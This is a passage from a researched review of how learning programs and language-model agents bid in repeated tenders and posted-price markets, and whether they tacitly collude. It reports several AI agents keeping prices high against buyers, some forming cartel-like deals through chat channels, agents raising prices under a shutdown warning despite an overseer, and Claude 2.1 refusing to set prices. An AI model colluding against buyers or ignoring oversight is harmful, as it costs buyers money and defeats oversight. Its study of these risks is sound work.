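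Over 100 runs, the final bid averaged about 0.6, and in about 95% of runs a supplier bid at least 0.5. Random bidding on this grid would average 0.5, so learning raised bids above that level instead of lowering them towards the benchmark. With three suppliers, the average was 2/6.

On such a coarse grid, the single tender has two equilibrium bids, 1/6 and 2/6. If both suppliers bid 2/6, each earns half of it, or 1/6, and neither gains by undercutting to 1/6, because winning the whole contract at that price also earns 1/6. A bid of 3/6 is not an equilibrium, because each supplier earns 1/4 by sharing and could earn 1/3 by undercutting to 2/6. Bids of 0.6 are therefore 1.8 times the higher equilibrium price and about 3.6 times the lower one, which is Tai's competitive bid. The price of 0.10 that better-informed bidders reached in the advertising simulation is also an equilibrium of a single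 auction, so they were competing fully.

With three suppliers, 2/6 is not an equilibrium because each would earn 1/9 by sharing and 1/6 by undercutting. The benchmark is therefore 1/6, and the average bid is twice that. Judged by ratios, a third supplier doesn't reduce the overcharge, even though the buyer pays far less. Ratios also depend heavily on the grid. If two suppliers could bid in hundredths, the highest competitive bid would be 0.02, and 0.6 would be 30 times as much. A steadier measure is how far bids have moved from the highest competitive bid towards the reserve price. They moved 40% of the way with two suppliers and 20% with three, compared with 73% in the advertising simulation after translation.

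Tai's suppliers receive every bid and still bid high, whereas the advertising programs competed when given information about winning bids. Tai's programs use the published bids to decide how to respond, but they still update one estimate at a time. Some learned responses look like punishment for undercutting, though examining them cannot establish that they keep the bids high.

### Other learning methods mostly compete

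Sadoune and colleagues reach a more reassuring conclusion with their two-price model, which they call the Minimum Price Markov Game. If all suppliers choose the high price, they share the contract at that price. If anyone chooses the fair price, those who do so share the contract and the others get nothing. The researchers tested five learning methods:

- Epsilon-greedy bidders track the average profit of each price, usually choose the better one and sometimes choose at random.
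- Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible profits for each price, draws a value from each range and picks the price with the higher draw.
- The upper confidence bound method, or UCB, adds a bonus to prices it has rarely tried and picks the highest total, with no randomness.
- Deep Q-learning replaces the list of estimates with a neural network.
- MAPPO uses a neural network to adjust the probability of choosing each price directly.

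The table gives the share of tenders in which every supplier chose the high price.

| Method | Two equal suppliers | Five equal suppliers | Five unequal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 58% | 43% | 8% |
| Deep Q-learning | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| MAPPO | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Thompson sampling | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Most of these figures reflect little or no coordination. The epsilon-greedy bidders explored 30% of the time, so two that otherwise always chose the fair price would both choose the high price about 2% of the time by chance. The deep Q-learning bidders produced almost exactly the mix of outcomes expected from two suppliers that each independently chose the fair price 60% of the time. These frequencies don't suggest that the bidders had learned to cooperate, although they had not learned to compete very well either.

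UCB is the exception because it never chooses at random. Two identical copies that start from the same point make the same choice in nearly every tender, so each collects little data on what undercutting would earn. Each estimates that the high price earns more, because when it bid high, its rival almost always did too.

Sadoune and colleagues conclude that the lowest-price rule is generally resilient to coordination that nobody designed. This result is partly due to their model, which allows only two prices. A supplier cannot bid just below its rival, so the drift that produced high prices in the advertising simulation cannot occur.

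However, studies with more prices also find that low bids depend on which programs are bidding. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced the low bids of the original selling auction and then varied the programs. The low bids disappeared when both bidders used Q-learning with different settings, and when a Q-learning bidder faced one using Thompson sampling or Exp3, a method that picks each bid with a probability that grows with its past profits. Bichler and colleagues describe algorithmic collusion in these auctions as the exception, not the rule.

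For posted prices, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026) prove in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* that sellers end up at the competitive price or next to it in several standard markets if they use methods that almost never choose an action whose average past profit is clearly lower than another's. Exp3 is one such method. In one of these markets, the cheapest seller takes all the demand, as in a tender. The main difference from procurement is that customers in these markets buy more when the price falls, while a city needs the same amount of road salt at any price. In the paper's experiments, prices stayed high only when all sellers used the same version of UCB or Q-learning. Mixing methods brought prices down quickly, and UCB's effect on prices shrank considerably with more than three sellers.

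### Why the Q-learning results disagree

Q-learning bidders do not always arrive at high prices. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) varied ten features of the market and the programs at once, in 1,024 runs of 100,000 selling auctions each. Every bidder again valued the item at 1. In procurement terms, the average price at the end was 0.18 in first-price auctions and 0.19 in second-price ones, so the large gap between the formats disappeared. Half the runs had a reserve price equivalent to a ceiling of 0.5, which holds the average down. Prices in individual configurations ranged from about zero to 0.7, so some programs stayed far from the benchmark.

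The number of bidders mattered most. Going from two to four lowered the price by 0.17, while raising the discount factor from zero to 0.95 increased it by 0.09. The update rule may explain the effect of the discount factor. At 0.95, losing a tender lowers the estimate for the program's highest-rated bid by half a percent, as in the example of the supplier at 4/6. At zero, the same loss would lower the estimate by 10%, and a supplier that had been undercut would respond much sooner.

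Rawat also contradicts the finding about information. Programs that updated all their estimates at once ended up with slightly higher procurement prices than those that updated one at a time, even in first-price auctions. The experiments rank the influences on price but do not show how the programs arrive at it, so they do not explain the reversal. One plausible cause is that Rawat's programs explore more. They begin by bidding entirely at random and cut back over the first 90,000 auctions, so they have far more chances to discover that undercutting is profitable than programs that make about 125 random bids in a million auctions. Bichler and colleagues review research on posted prices that likewise found no collusion among Q-learning sellers that explored enough.

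Heavy exploration cannot be the full explanation, because Tai's suppliers also made thousands of random bids and still ended up at 0.6. Unlike most of Rawat's suppliers, they remembered both previous bids and chose from a coarser grid, on which undercutting costs more. No experiment has yet varied these features one at a time in a procurement setting.

### When costs change from tender to tender

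In all the simulations that have produced high prices so far, costs or values stay fixed throughout the run. Real suppliers' costs change with their order books, fuel prices and distance from the job. A program bidding for such a supplier has to learn a bid for each cost level, and a rival's high bid may mean only that the rival is busy.

Bichler and colleagues gave their advertising bidders values that changed at random from one auction to the next and found no systematic departure from the competitive benchmark. Rawat did something similar with Q-learning bidders whose values were partly private and partly shared. If values are evenly spread, the published effects imply that in a first-price auction, in procurement terms, two suppliers charged about 0.60 on average, against a benchmark of 0.67, and four charged about 0.54, against 0.45.

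Two suppliers bid more aggressively than the benchmark, as people in laboratory auctions often do, and four bid less aggressively. It is more likely that the programs had trouble learning the right bid for each value than that they colluded tacitly. Collusion would probably produce the opposite pattern, since high bids are easier to sustain with two suppliers than with four. Whatever the cause, the buyer facing four suppliers still overpays by a fifth.

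### What more capable agents do in electricity markets

Electricity markets are a form of procurement in which the same few generators compete every day. The grid operator buys from the generators with the lowest offers, but pays every generator at a given location the same price rather than its own bid. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) simulated four generators on a small network. Each used a deep learning agent that remembered its own past bids and results and the prices at every location. The agents trained for 100,000 market rounds in each of 18 scenarios, with demand and costs fixed within each scenario.

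Prices were only modestly above the competitive level where power could flow freely, but much higher where the lines were congested, especially when demand was high and the generators had similar costs. Congestion lets a generator raise prices even without coordination, because customers behind a full line cannot buy elsewhere. The researchers therefore tested the agents' behaviour in the three scenarios that looked most suspicious. They forced one agent to undercut the others and watched the response. They retrained the agents with little memory and almost no weight on future profits. They also let the generators take turns making their most profitable immediate move, to see whether undercutting increased profits at first and then left them worse off.

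Two of the three scenarios passed all the tests for tacit collusion, and in the third, congestion alone caused the high prices. In the two that passed, bids stayed at similar levels after the researchers removed memory and foresight, so congestion accounted for part of the high prices there too. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou chose the scenarios because they looked suspicious, so two out of three is not an estimate of how common such outcomes are. Still, the result shows that high prices do not require basic Q-learning or agents with identical costs; the generators' costs differed in both collusive scenarios.

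The agents bid separately after training, but during training the part of each agent that judged its decisions could use information about the whole market, including the other agents. Rival firms would lack this advantage because they would not normally train their software together.

### How long is 100,000 tenders?

A supplier that entered one tender every working day, about 250 a year, would need 400 years to enter 100,000 auctions and 4,000 years to enter the million in each advertising run. In Rawat, the typical Q-learning run took about 55,000 auctions to settle when values were fixed and 89,000 when they changed. The fastest method, a version of Thompson sampling, needed 10,000, which would still take the supplier 40 years.

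These figures partly reflect the researchers' choices. Rawat's fixed-value programs spread their exploration over 90,000 rounds, and a shorter schedule might produce similar bids sooner. Tai suggests that more advanced algorithms may learn faster. But learning would have to be 80 times as fast as in Tai's simulation to fit into five years of daily tenders. The supplier would also be experimenting on real contracts, and would win some of them at random prices below cost. Tai acknowledges that the learning period could bring large losses.

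The objection is weaker in markets where prices are set more often. Banchio and Skrzypacz expect many advertisers to take part in thousands of auctions a day, so a million could pass within a year. A market that clears every hour reaches 100,000 rounds in 11 years. Petrol stations can change their prices many times a day, and they provide some evidence from outside simulations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites a study of German stations with a single local competitor, where margins rose by 28% once both had adopted pricing software. Margins did not change at stations with no local competitor. But petrol stations post their prices in public and can respond to each other within the day, which suppliers in a sealed tender cannot do.

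A supplier could avoid the long wait by training its program in a simulation before using it in real tenders. A computer can easily run 100,000 simulated tenders, and published bid records would help to make them realistic. But the supplier also has to simulate its rivals, and it does not know their costs or their software. The obvious substitute is a copy of its own program. Two copies trained together may well arrive at high bids, but the real rival is either a program trained with other bidders or a person. According to Bichler and colleagues, researchers found that collusion broke down when they moved collusive pricing programs from their training environment into a different market. The programs could start learning again in real tenders, but then they would need the long run of tenders that the simulation was supposed to replace.

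It is also unclear whether firms would choose Q-learning. Bichler and colleagues see little evidence that it is important or widespread in commercial pricing, although researchers often study it. A supplier without years of bidding data could more easily use a language model, which can propose a price in the supplier's first tender.

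## What do bidders built on language models do?

In some experiments, agents built on large language models reached prices well above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to collude. In other experiments they competed, and in one case a single reminder in the instructions changed whether they did. Nearly all of this evidence comes from selling auctions and posted prices rather than procurement.

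### How such a bidder works

A language model takes in text and returns text, so it needs surrounding software to act as a bidder. Before each auction, the software assembles a prompt, the text the model receives, and then reads the bid from the model's reply. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer gave each bidder a prompt with four main parts: an instruction in everyday language to maximise long-run profit, the value of the item, the notes the bidder had written for itself last time, and a record of the last 100 auctions. The bidder replied with its thoughts, new notes and a bid.

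The model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent's notes connect one bid to the next. In one run the item was worth $1. The agent bid $0.90 in the first auction, won, and learned that $0.30 would have been enough. In its notes for the second auction, it proposed testing a much lower bid. It bid $0.40 and lost to a bid of $0.50.

Erasing the notes made GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, worse at setting prices. For a product that had no competitor, it settled on the most profitable price in all 12 runs with its notes and in only 6 of 12 without them. Some designs don't ask for written thoughts. *Market-Bench* (2026), which tests models as retailers that buy stock in sealed auctions won by the highest bids, accepts only quantities and prices. A version of this test for suppliers would have to include the cost of the job, the reserve price if the buyer had published it, and whatever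 the buyer had disclosed about earlier tenders.

A bidder built on a language model needs no long training because its developers have already trained the model to follow instructions and on a vast amount of text, much of it about prices, margins and competitors. It can therefore make a reasonable first bid, unlike a Q-learning bidder, which starts untrained. The model does not change as it bids, and anything it learns goes into the notes and the record. In the test without a competitor, GPT-4 earned 99% of the highest possible profit in nearly all rounds after the first hundred. Four other models from the same period did much worse, and one of them, Claude 2.1, ended two of its three runs by refusing to set a price.

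Many experiments with these agents last 300 rounds. A supplier that bids every working day would take a little over a year to bid that many times, compared with 400 years for a Q-learning simulation of 100,000 rounds. A supplier that bids once a month would still take 25 years to reach 300 rounds.

### An auction in which one reminder changed the price

Fish and colleagues used this design to rerun the selling auction in which Banchio and Skrzypacz had found high profits for Q-learning bidders. Two agents competed 300 times for an item worth the same fixed amount to both. After each auction, the winner learned the lowest bid that would have won, and the loser learned the winning bid. In the competitive benchmark, agents bid the item's full value, or within a cent or two of it, and make almost no profit. The researchers collected the data in March 2024, using the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

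Fish and colleagues compared two prompts. Both made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agents to explore many strategies. The first also included a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments and so higher profits when the agents win, and the second included a reminder that higher bids make winning more likely. Both reminders are true, and neither mentions cooperating with the rival. A bidder's profit averaged 11.5% of the item's value in the 12 runs with the first prompt and 0.6% in the 12 runs with the second.

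In procurement terms, the bidders are two suppliers with zero costs, facing a reserve price of 1. With the first prompt, the buyer would pay 0.23 per tender, all of it profit for the suppliers. With the second, the buyer would pay about 0.01, a competitive price. Q-learning bidders with the same information about winning bids ended up competing, but GPT-4 with the first prompt kept prices well above the benchmark.

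Findings from auctions in which bidders are buying are less certain to apply to procurement for language models than for Q-learning programs. A Q-learning program responds only to profits, and those are the same numbers whether it is buying or supplying. A language model also responds to words, so it might bid differently if the prompt described it as a contractor competing for work, but nobody has published a test of this.

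In procurement, the first reminder would be that higher bids bring more profit when they win. A sales manager could easily write that without thinking of collusion, and an investigator would find nothing suspicious in it. This sensitivity to the prompt's wording also limits what any single experiment can establish. If the researchers had tried only the second prompt, they would have concluded that GPT-4 bids competitively in this auction.

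### Other wordings and a newer model

The main experiment in the same paper used posted prices. Two sellers of similar products set their prices 300 times, and the more expensive one still made some sales because customers' tastes differed. Undercutting was therefore less rewarding than in a tender, where the more expensive supplier gets nothing.

Here too, the researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. One repeated that profit mattered most, and the other said that pricing below the competitor usually brings more sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first brought the sellers close to monopoly profit. When the two sellers had different prompts, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the seller whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more than the other.

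In theory, bidders that care less about the future find it harder to keep prices high. Fish and colleagues therefore reworded the second prompt to say that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. The average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. The competitive price would have been 1.47, and the monopoly price was 1.92. The agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars as before. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, led the model to give it more weight.

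A more direct instruction may work better. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), also a study of posted prices, reports that agents responded when the prompt told them to avoid collusion, although it did not explain how. Its wider results held for GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model. Pairs of patient agents kept prices high, and differences between the agents weakened the effect.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated their posted-price experiment with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The average price was 1.79, still well above the competitive price of 1.47. They did not repeat their auction experiment. They also used only the prompt that stresses profit, so the rerun does not show whether GPT-5.2 is as sensitive to wording as GPT-4 was.

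### What the agents are shown

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a posted-price market that is much closer to a tender than this one. The cheapest seller takes all the demand, sellers tied for the lowest price split it, and buyers take the same total amount at any price up to a ceiling. These payoffs are the same as in a sealed-bid tender with a reserve price. If the sellers see one another's prices after each round, the market corresponds to a tender in which the buyer publishes every bid.

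The models included Google's Gemini 3 Flash, about a year old, and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers first paired agents like those Fish and colleagues had designed, which received a detailed record of past prices and made a new decision every round. In five runs of 300 rounds each, the sellers captured about 85% of the gap between their cost and the ceiling. Most of the conventional learning programs the researchers tried in this market ended up competing, though many took hundreds of thousands of rounds to do so.

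A second design led to nearly competitive prices, and the buyers kept 95% of the gap. These agents received only a summary of their own results, without the rival's prices. Every 25 or 50 rounds, they assigned a probability to each possible price, and the software used those probabilities to draw the actual prices.

Bichler and colleagues tested these changes separately in a market where products differ. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made no difference. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the excess over the competitive price, as did replacing the detailed record with a summary. Doing both lowered it further. The sizes of these effects are rough because each version had only five runs, and results varied widely between them.

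This effect is the opposite of what Banchio and Skrzypacz found for Q-learning, where more information made the programs compete. Their programs used it to calculate what other bids would have earned. A language model can also use it to assess its rival. When the agents had detailed records and could see their rival's prices, at least 96% of their notes dealt with the rival, compared with at most 6% when they had summaries and the prices were hidden. Such notes don't reliably explain why a model chose a price, but prices were also higher when the agents had more information.

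A public buyer has some reason to withhold losing bids, although hiding information does not guarantee competition. In one run, only one of the two agents could see the other's prices. The other agent gradually learned from its own sales that it could still sell at high prices, and it raised its prices to follow its rival's. The market price averaged 0.26, compared with almost exactly the ceiling of 0.36 in a run where both agents could see each other's prices. Competitive prices would have been no higher than about 0.13.

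High prices also depended on a rival not undercutting them. One conventional program used its rival's published price to calculate what every possible price would have earned. It kept its price just below the language-model agent's and took 71% of the profit over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds, the agent stopped keeping its price high, and both prices fell to about 0.19.

Firms might adopt language-model agents even if the agents never led to high prices, because they can earn more than other bidding programs. Against four common learning methods, the agents that received only summaries earned 71 to 72% of the total profit over 2,000 rounds, mostly by undercutting programs that were still experimenting.

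### Do more bidders restore competition?

Bidders built on language models colluded tacitly in repeated Dutch auctions. In *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, Tolety had several language models decide when to accept a payout posted by a platform, with no way to communicate. In a Dutch auction for sellers, the payout normally rises until a bidder accepts it. Each bidder in effect chooses the lowest payment it will take, and the lowest bidder wins and receives that amount. In a single round, this is the same decision as writing a sealed bid. Only the winning bid is disclosed, because the losers never reveal how long they would have waited.

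Tolety compares the gain from accepting early with the value of continued cooperation to derive a threshold at which silent collusion becomes sustainable. Such thresholds usually rise with the number of bidders, as they did for suppliers who all bid the reserve price. Consistent with the theory, simulated prices were above the competitive level in small auctions and returned to it as the number of bidders grew. The paper appeared in November 2025, so its models are all more than a year old.

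Tolety also reports that some of the coordination relied on a focal point, an obvious moment to accept. Focal points could help make up for the lack of a shared plan, which kept silent human pairs from coordinating in the laboratory. Models trained on similar text may well settle on the same moment or round number, and this is even more likely if rivals run the same model. In that case, according to *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026), linked bids can cost the auctioneer money without any messages.

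Results from the winner-takes-all market are less reassuring. Bichler and colleagues ran it once with three agents that had detailed records, and the price repeatedly collapsed and recovered, averaging 0.26 in the last 100 rounds. In a single run with four such agents, early attempts to raise the price failed, but from round 74 all four stayed at the ceiling of 0.36. When groups of three mixed agents of different designs, prices ended at or close to the competitive level. Single runs cannot measure the effect of an extra bidder, but they show that four agents can sometimes keep prices high, which in theory is harder for four than for two.

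### Simulated drug tenders

China buys many off-patent drugs through a national programme that pools demand, sets a ceiling price and divides a guaranteed volume among a fixed number of lowest bidders. *ProcureGym* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulates this programme using data on 325 drugs. In one version, the suppliers were agents running on Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model from Alibaba. The agents bid 50 times for each drug. Each received its own cost, the ceiling price and the number of winners, along with its last few bids and profits, its rank, and how its price compared with the market average.

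Of these studies, Wang and colleagues' comes closest to examining language-model suppliers in real tenders, but they set out to predict prices and winners and did not calculate a competitive benchmark or test for collusion. The agents' bids correctly predicted 66% of the winners, compared with 75% for programs trained by reinforcement learning (trial-and-error methods that include Q-learning) and 64% for simple pricing rules. Because suppliers' costs are confidential, the researchers had to assume them, and set most between 5% and 30% of the ceiling.

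The published examples include both very low and very high bids. In one tender, three suppliers competed for two places under a ceiling of 1.08 yuan. An agent with a cost of 0.19 had been winning at 0.245, although the market average was about 0.91. It raised its bid only to 0.25, though it could probably have bid far more and still won a place. In another tender, an agent with a cost of 222 yuan was winning at 2,350 under a ceiling of 2,400, and lowered its bid only to 2,320.

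The second bid may not involve any coordination. Several suppliers win each tender, and a loser can still sell the drug outside the guaranteed volume, so a supplier has less to gain from undercutting than in a tender with one winner. Profits also varied widely with the choice of model. On seven of the drugs, Qwen3 suppliers earned an average total profit of 85 million yuan, while suppliers running on GPT-5.4, released in early 2026, earned 53 million under the same rules.

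As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether suppliers built on language models collude tacitly in repeated sealed-bid tenders won by the lowest bid. Such a test would need suppliers' costs to change from one tender to the next, since both the auction of Fish and colleagues and the winner-takes-all market kept costs fixed.

### Agents that can talk to each other

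Some of the most striking reports of collusion by language models come from experiments that gave the agents a chat channel. If the agents use it to agree on prices, their collusion is explicit rather than tacit, even if nobody suggested it. Experiments that tell agents to cooperate are even weaker evidence of tacit collusion, because high prices may only mean that the agents followed instructions.

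*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a sealed-bid market in which three buyer agents and three seller agents traded for eight rounds. The agents' instructions were to maximise profit, and they included how to send messages but not what to use them for. Sellers proposed minimum prices and took turns winning, much as members of human cartels do. When sellers could no longer message one another, some made deals with buyers instead.

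The post covers 13 models, in versions from the first seven months of 2025. The share of games with a high "illegality score" ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. One of the 13 models tested, o3, assigned these scores after reading the game logs. The scores measure how incriminating the conversations looked, not how far prices rose above a competitive benchmark.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with and without a communication channel. Five sellers and five buyers traded metal for 30 rounds, and both sides could change their offers. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. Most sellers ran on GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and some on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025).

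GPT-4.1 sellers that could send messages kept their asking prices above $90, while those that could not did so only in the first ten rounds. This is evidence against tacit collusion, but the setting favoured competition more than a tender does, because the buyers were also agents and could hold out for a better price. A city that needs road salt normally takes the lowest acceptable bid.

Sellers with a chat channel asked for more but earned less in total than sellers without one, about $451 against $613, because buyers often refused to pay. The ranges around the two figures overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

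Agrawal and colleagues also varied the pressure on sellers that could communicate. In some sessions, they included a message from the chief executive warning that the agent would be decommissioned if it failed to keep healthy profit margins. In others, they stated in the prompt that an overseer was reading the messages and that colluding sellers would lose their licence.

| GPT-4.1 sellers | Average trade price |
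|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 |
| Messages | $90.52 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 |
| Messages and a warning from the chief executive | $96.26 |
| Messages, an overseer and the warning | $96.16 |

The overseer lowered prices when used alone but made almost no difference once the chief executive had demanded higher margins. The warning did not mention rivals or tell the agents to coordinate, yet it changed the average price much more than the chat channel did.

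## Does it matter if rival suppliers use the same AI model?

It can matter, because a shared model may lead rival suppliers to the same high bid, which could cost the buyer a great deal. Or it may only correlate their errors, so that both bid slightly too high for one contract and slightly too low for another. At the level of correlation researchers have measured, this costs the buyer very little. The evidence on high prices comes from settings with posted prices, and the evidence on errors comes from a simulated selling auction, so neither effect has been tested directly in procurement.

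Conventional learning programs kept posted prices high mainly when every seller ran the same program. Rival suppliers may also use the same language model, because firms choose from a short list of providers. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) cites OpenAI's April 2024 announcement that 92% of Fortune 500 companies used its products, though that figure covers all uses, not just pricing.

### How a shared model could settle on high prices

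Cao and Hu's paper is pure theory. In every round, two sellers ask the same language model whether to charge a high or a low price, and they follow its advice. If both charge the high price, each earns 2r, where r is between 1 and 2. If both charge the low price, each earns 2. If they differ, the cheaper seller earns 2 + r and the other earns r. When r is 1.5, for example, a seller that charges the low price earns 3.5 instead of 3 if its rival charges the high price, and 2 instead of 1.5 if its rival charges the low price. Each seller therefore earns more by charging the low price whatever its rival does, so low prices are the competitive benchmark.

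In each round the model leans towards one of the two prices, the same one for both sellers. Its propensity is the chance that it leans towards the high price. Its output fidelity is the chance that its advice to a given seller matches the lean. At a fidelity of 1 the sellers always get the same advice, and at 0.5 the advice is random. Fidelity falls if managers override the advice or raise the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words.

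From time to time, the provider retrains the model on both sellers' results. It compares the average profits from high and low prices and shifts the model's propensity towards whichever earned more.

Suppose that the propensity is 0.5 and the fidelity 0.85. A seller that charges the high price then has a high-priced rival about 75% of the time and earns 2.62 on average. A seller that charges the low price has a high-priced rival only about 25% of the time and earns 2.38. High prices look better, so retraining raises the propensity. At a fidelity of 0.7, the sellers' prices match less often, high prices earn 2.37 against 2.63 for low ones, and retraining lowers the propensity. High prices can last only if the fidelity is above

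(1 + √((2 − r)/r))/2

which is 0.789 when r is 1.5.

The comparison is misleading because high prices earn more only when the rival got the same advice. Identical copies of UCB made the same mistake in the simulation by Sadoune and colleagues. This is not tacit collusion, because neither seller avoids undercutting the other for fear of how it would respond. Cao and Hu removed the word "collusion" from their paper's title when they revised it.

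When fidelity is above the threshold, the outcome also depends on the initial propensity. At a fidelity of 0.85, an initial propensity below 0.154 falls to zero, while a higher one settles at 0.846, where both sellers charge the high price in about 61% of rounds. Chance has more influence when the provider retrains on small batches of data. In simulations that started at a propensity of 0.5, 3 of 20 markets ended at high prices when the provider retrained after every round, compared with all 20 when it retrained every 64 rounds.

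Firms usually want consistent answers from a pricing tool, so they set the temperature near zero, which raises fidelity. In the revised version of their paper, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, Cao and Hu conclude that using different providers or adding randomness to the advice pushes prices towards the competitive level.

In a tender, the supplier with the higher bid earns nothing, so the threshold changes. Suppose costs are zero, the high bid is the reserve price of 1 and the low bid is 0.5. The same reasoning gives a threshold of about 0.78. If the low bid is 0.9, the threshold is about 0.97, because a supplier can win the whole contract by lowering its bid only slightly. When small undercuts are possible, high bids persist only if both suppliers almost always get the same advice.

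The retraining step is the least realistic part of the theory. Cao and Hu point out that some providers train on customers' conversations by default, but a provider would also need to learn how profitable the bids were, and the tenders would have to influence the model despite all the other training data. High prices don't require retraining, though, if the model already tends toward high bids when suppliers start using it.

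### What happened when researchers mixed models

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, found that some models do. Four sellers of similar products posted prices for 200 rounds. Each had a cost of 1, could see everyone's prices from the last 20 rounds, and could not communicate. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four developers: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times in September 2026.

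The table gives averages for the last 50 rounds. In the profit column, 0% is the competitive profit and 100% the monopoly profit. For each mix, the last column averages the prices its models reached in same-model markets.

| Sellers | Profit | Price | Same-model average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | |
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | |
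| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 2.10 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 1.90 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 1.71 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 2.46 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 2.27 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2.07 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 2.08 |

The four GPT sellers earned low profits because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying, not because they were competing.

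Copies of some models chose the same opening price before seeing any rival's. All 220 Gemini sellers in the experiment opened at exactly 3.00, and all 220 Claude sellers at exactly 2.50. The temperature was 1, so ordinary randomness in the output was not enough to make their prices differ. Silent human pairs in the laboratory had no common starting point like this. But Lee gave every seller the same prompt as well as the same model, whereas rival suppliers would write their own prompts. GPT and DeepSeek sellers opened at widely varying prices even with identical prompts.

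Mixing models did not reliably reduce profits. They averaged 31% in mixed markets and 40% in same-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Buyers care about price, however, and the average price in each of the seven mixes was lower than in the corresponding same-model markets. Lee did not test this difference for statistical significance. Among two-model mixes, the largest price gaps involved GPT, whose same-model markets had prices above the monopoly price. A reserve price would prevent such high prices in a tender.

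The clearest evidence that using different models keeps prices down comes from the market with one seller of each model, where the price came close to the competitive level. But diversity does not always have this effect, since a mix of Gemini and Claude earned more than either model did among its own copies.

Some of these pairings would probably fail to keep prices high in a tender. When Gemini and DeepSeek sellers competed, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. DeepSeek earned more, but Gemini still had customers and rarely responded. In a tender, the DeepSeek suppliers would win every contract at those prices, and Gemini would have little reason to keep its bids high. The pairing of Gemini and Claude is more worrying for a buyer because their profits were practically equal in 14 of 20 runs, and Lee attributes such ties to sellers often settling on exactly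 the same price.

Research on markets with two firms also gives little reason to expect different models to compete. Fish and colleagues report that their posted-price findings held when the two sellers used different pricing agents. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which firms chose quantities instead of prices, and pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

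Two suppliers can also run the same model but set it up differently. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* paired sellers that ran a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, in 10 runs of up to 1,000 rounds per condition. When both sellers were told to value future profits and could see each other's past prices, their prices ended 22% above the competitive level. The markup was only 10% when one seller was told to consider only immediate profit, and 7% when one seller could not see its rival's prices.

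Pairing the model with a 14-billion-parameter version left prices 21% above the benchmark, although the sellers took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195. Both versions derive from DeepSeek-R1, so this pairing does not test models with separate origins. When the model competed against a Q-learning program, prices never settled and ended only 2% to 8% above the benchmark.

Differences in set-up did not always bring prices so close to the benchmark. With GPT-5-mini, prices ended 57% above the benchmark for identical sellers, 36% above it for sellers with unequal patience and 42% above it for sellers with unequal information. Each figure is based on five runs. Bichler and colleagues warn competition authorities that checking an agent's model and prompt is not enough, because its price also depends on how the firm deploys it.

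### When only the errors are shared

Two suppliers may bid at the competitive level on average and still make the same mistakes. For instance, if both use a model that overprices winter deliveries, a city that orders road salt in January will get two high bids, even though neither supplier is trying to keep prices up.

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* measured how closely such errors match in a simulated first-price selling auction. The researchers gave each of 20 models from 19 developers three different prompts, making 60 bidders, and ran 200 rounds at each of five temperatures. They predicted every bid from six features of the order on sale, including its size and urgency, and subtracted the prediction from the actual bid. They then calculated the correlation between what was left of two bidders' bids, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means moving in perfect step.

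At a temperature of 0.3, the correlation was 0.053 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.078) for two bidders running the same model and 0.0001 for bidders running different models. Averages for individual developers ranged from −0.05 to 0.17, so sharing a model does not always produce shared errors. The same-model correlation fell to 0.009 at a temperature of 0.6 and was practically zero at 1 and above.

The correlation also depends on how much of the bids the researchers could explain. When they used only two of the six features, it was 0.110 between bidders using the same model and 0.023 between bidders using different ones. Much of that came from bidders responding to the order in similar ways, such as by bidding more for larger orders, as any competent bidders would.

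Rival suppliers' cost estimates may share more error than their bids do. The paper contrasts its result with research on forecasting, where the errors of models from three developers had a correlation of about 0.77. Estimating a job's cost is also forecasting, so if rivals both use language models for it, their estimates could be wrong in the same direction even if the models come from different providers.

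### What shared errors cost the buyer

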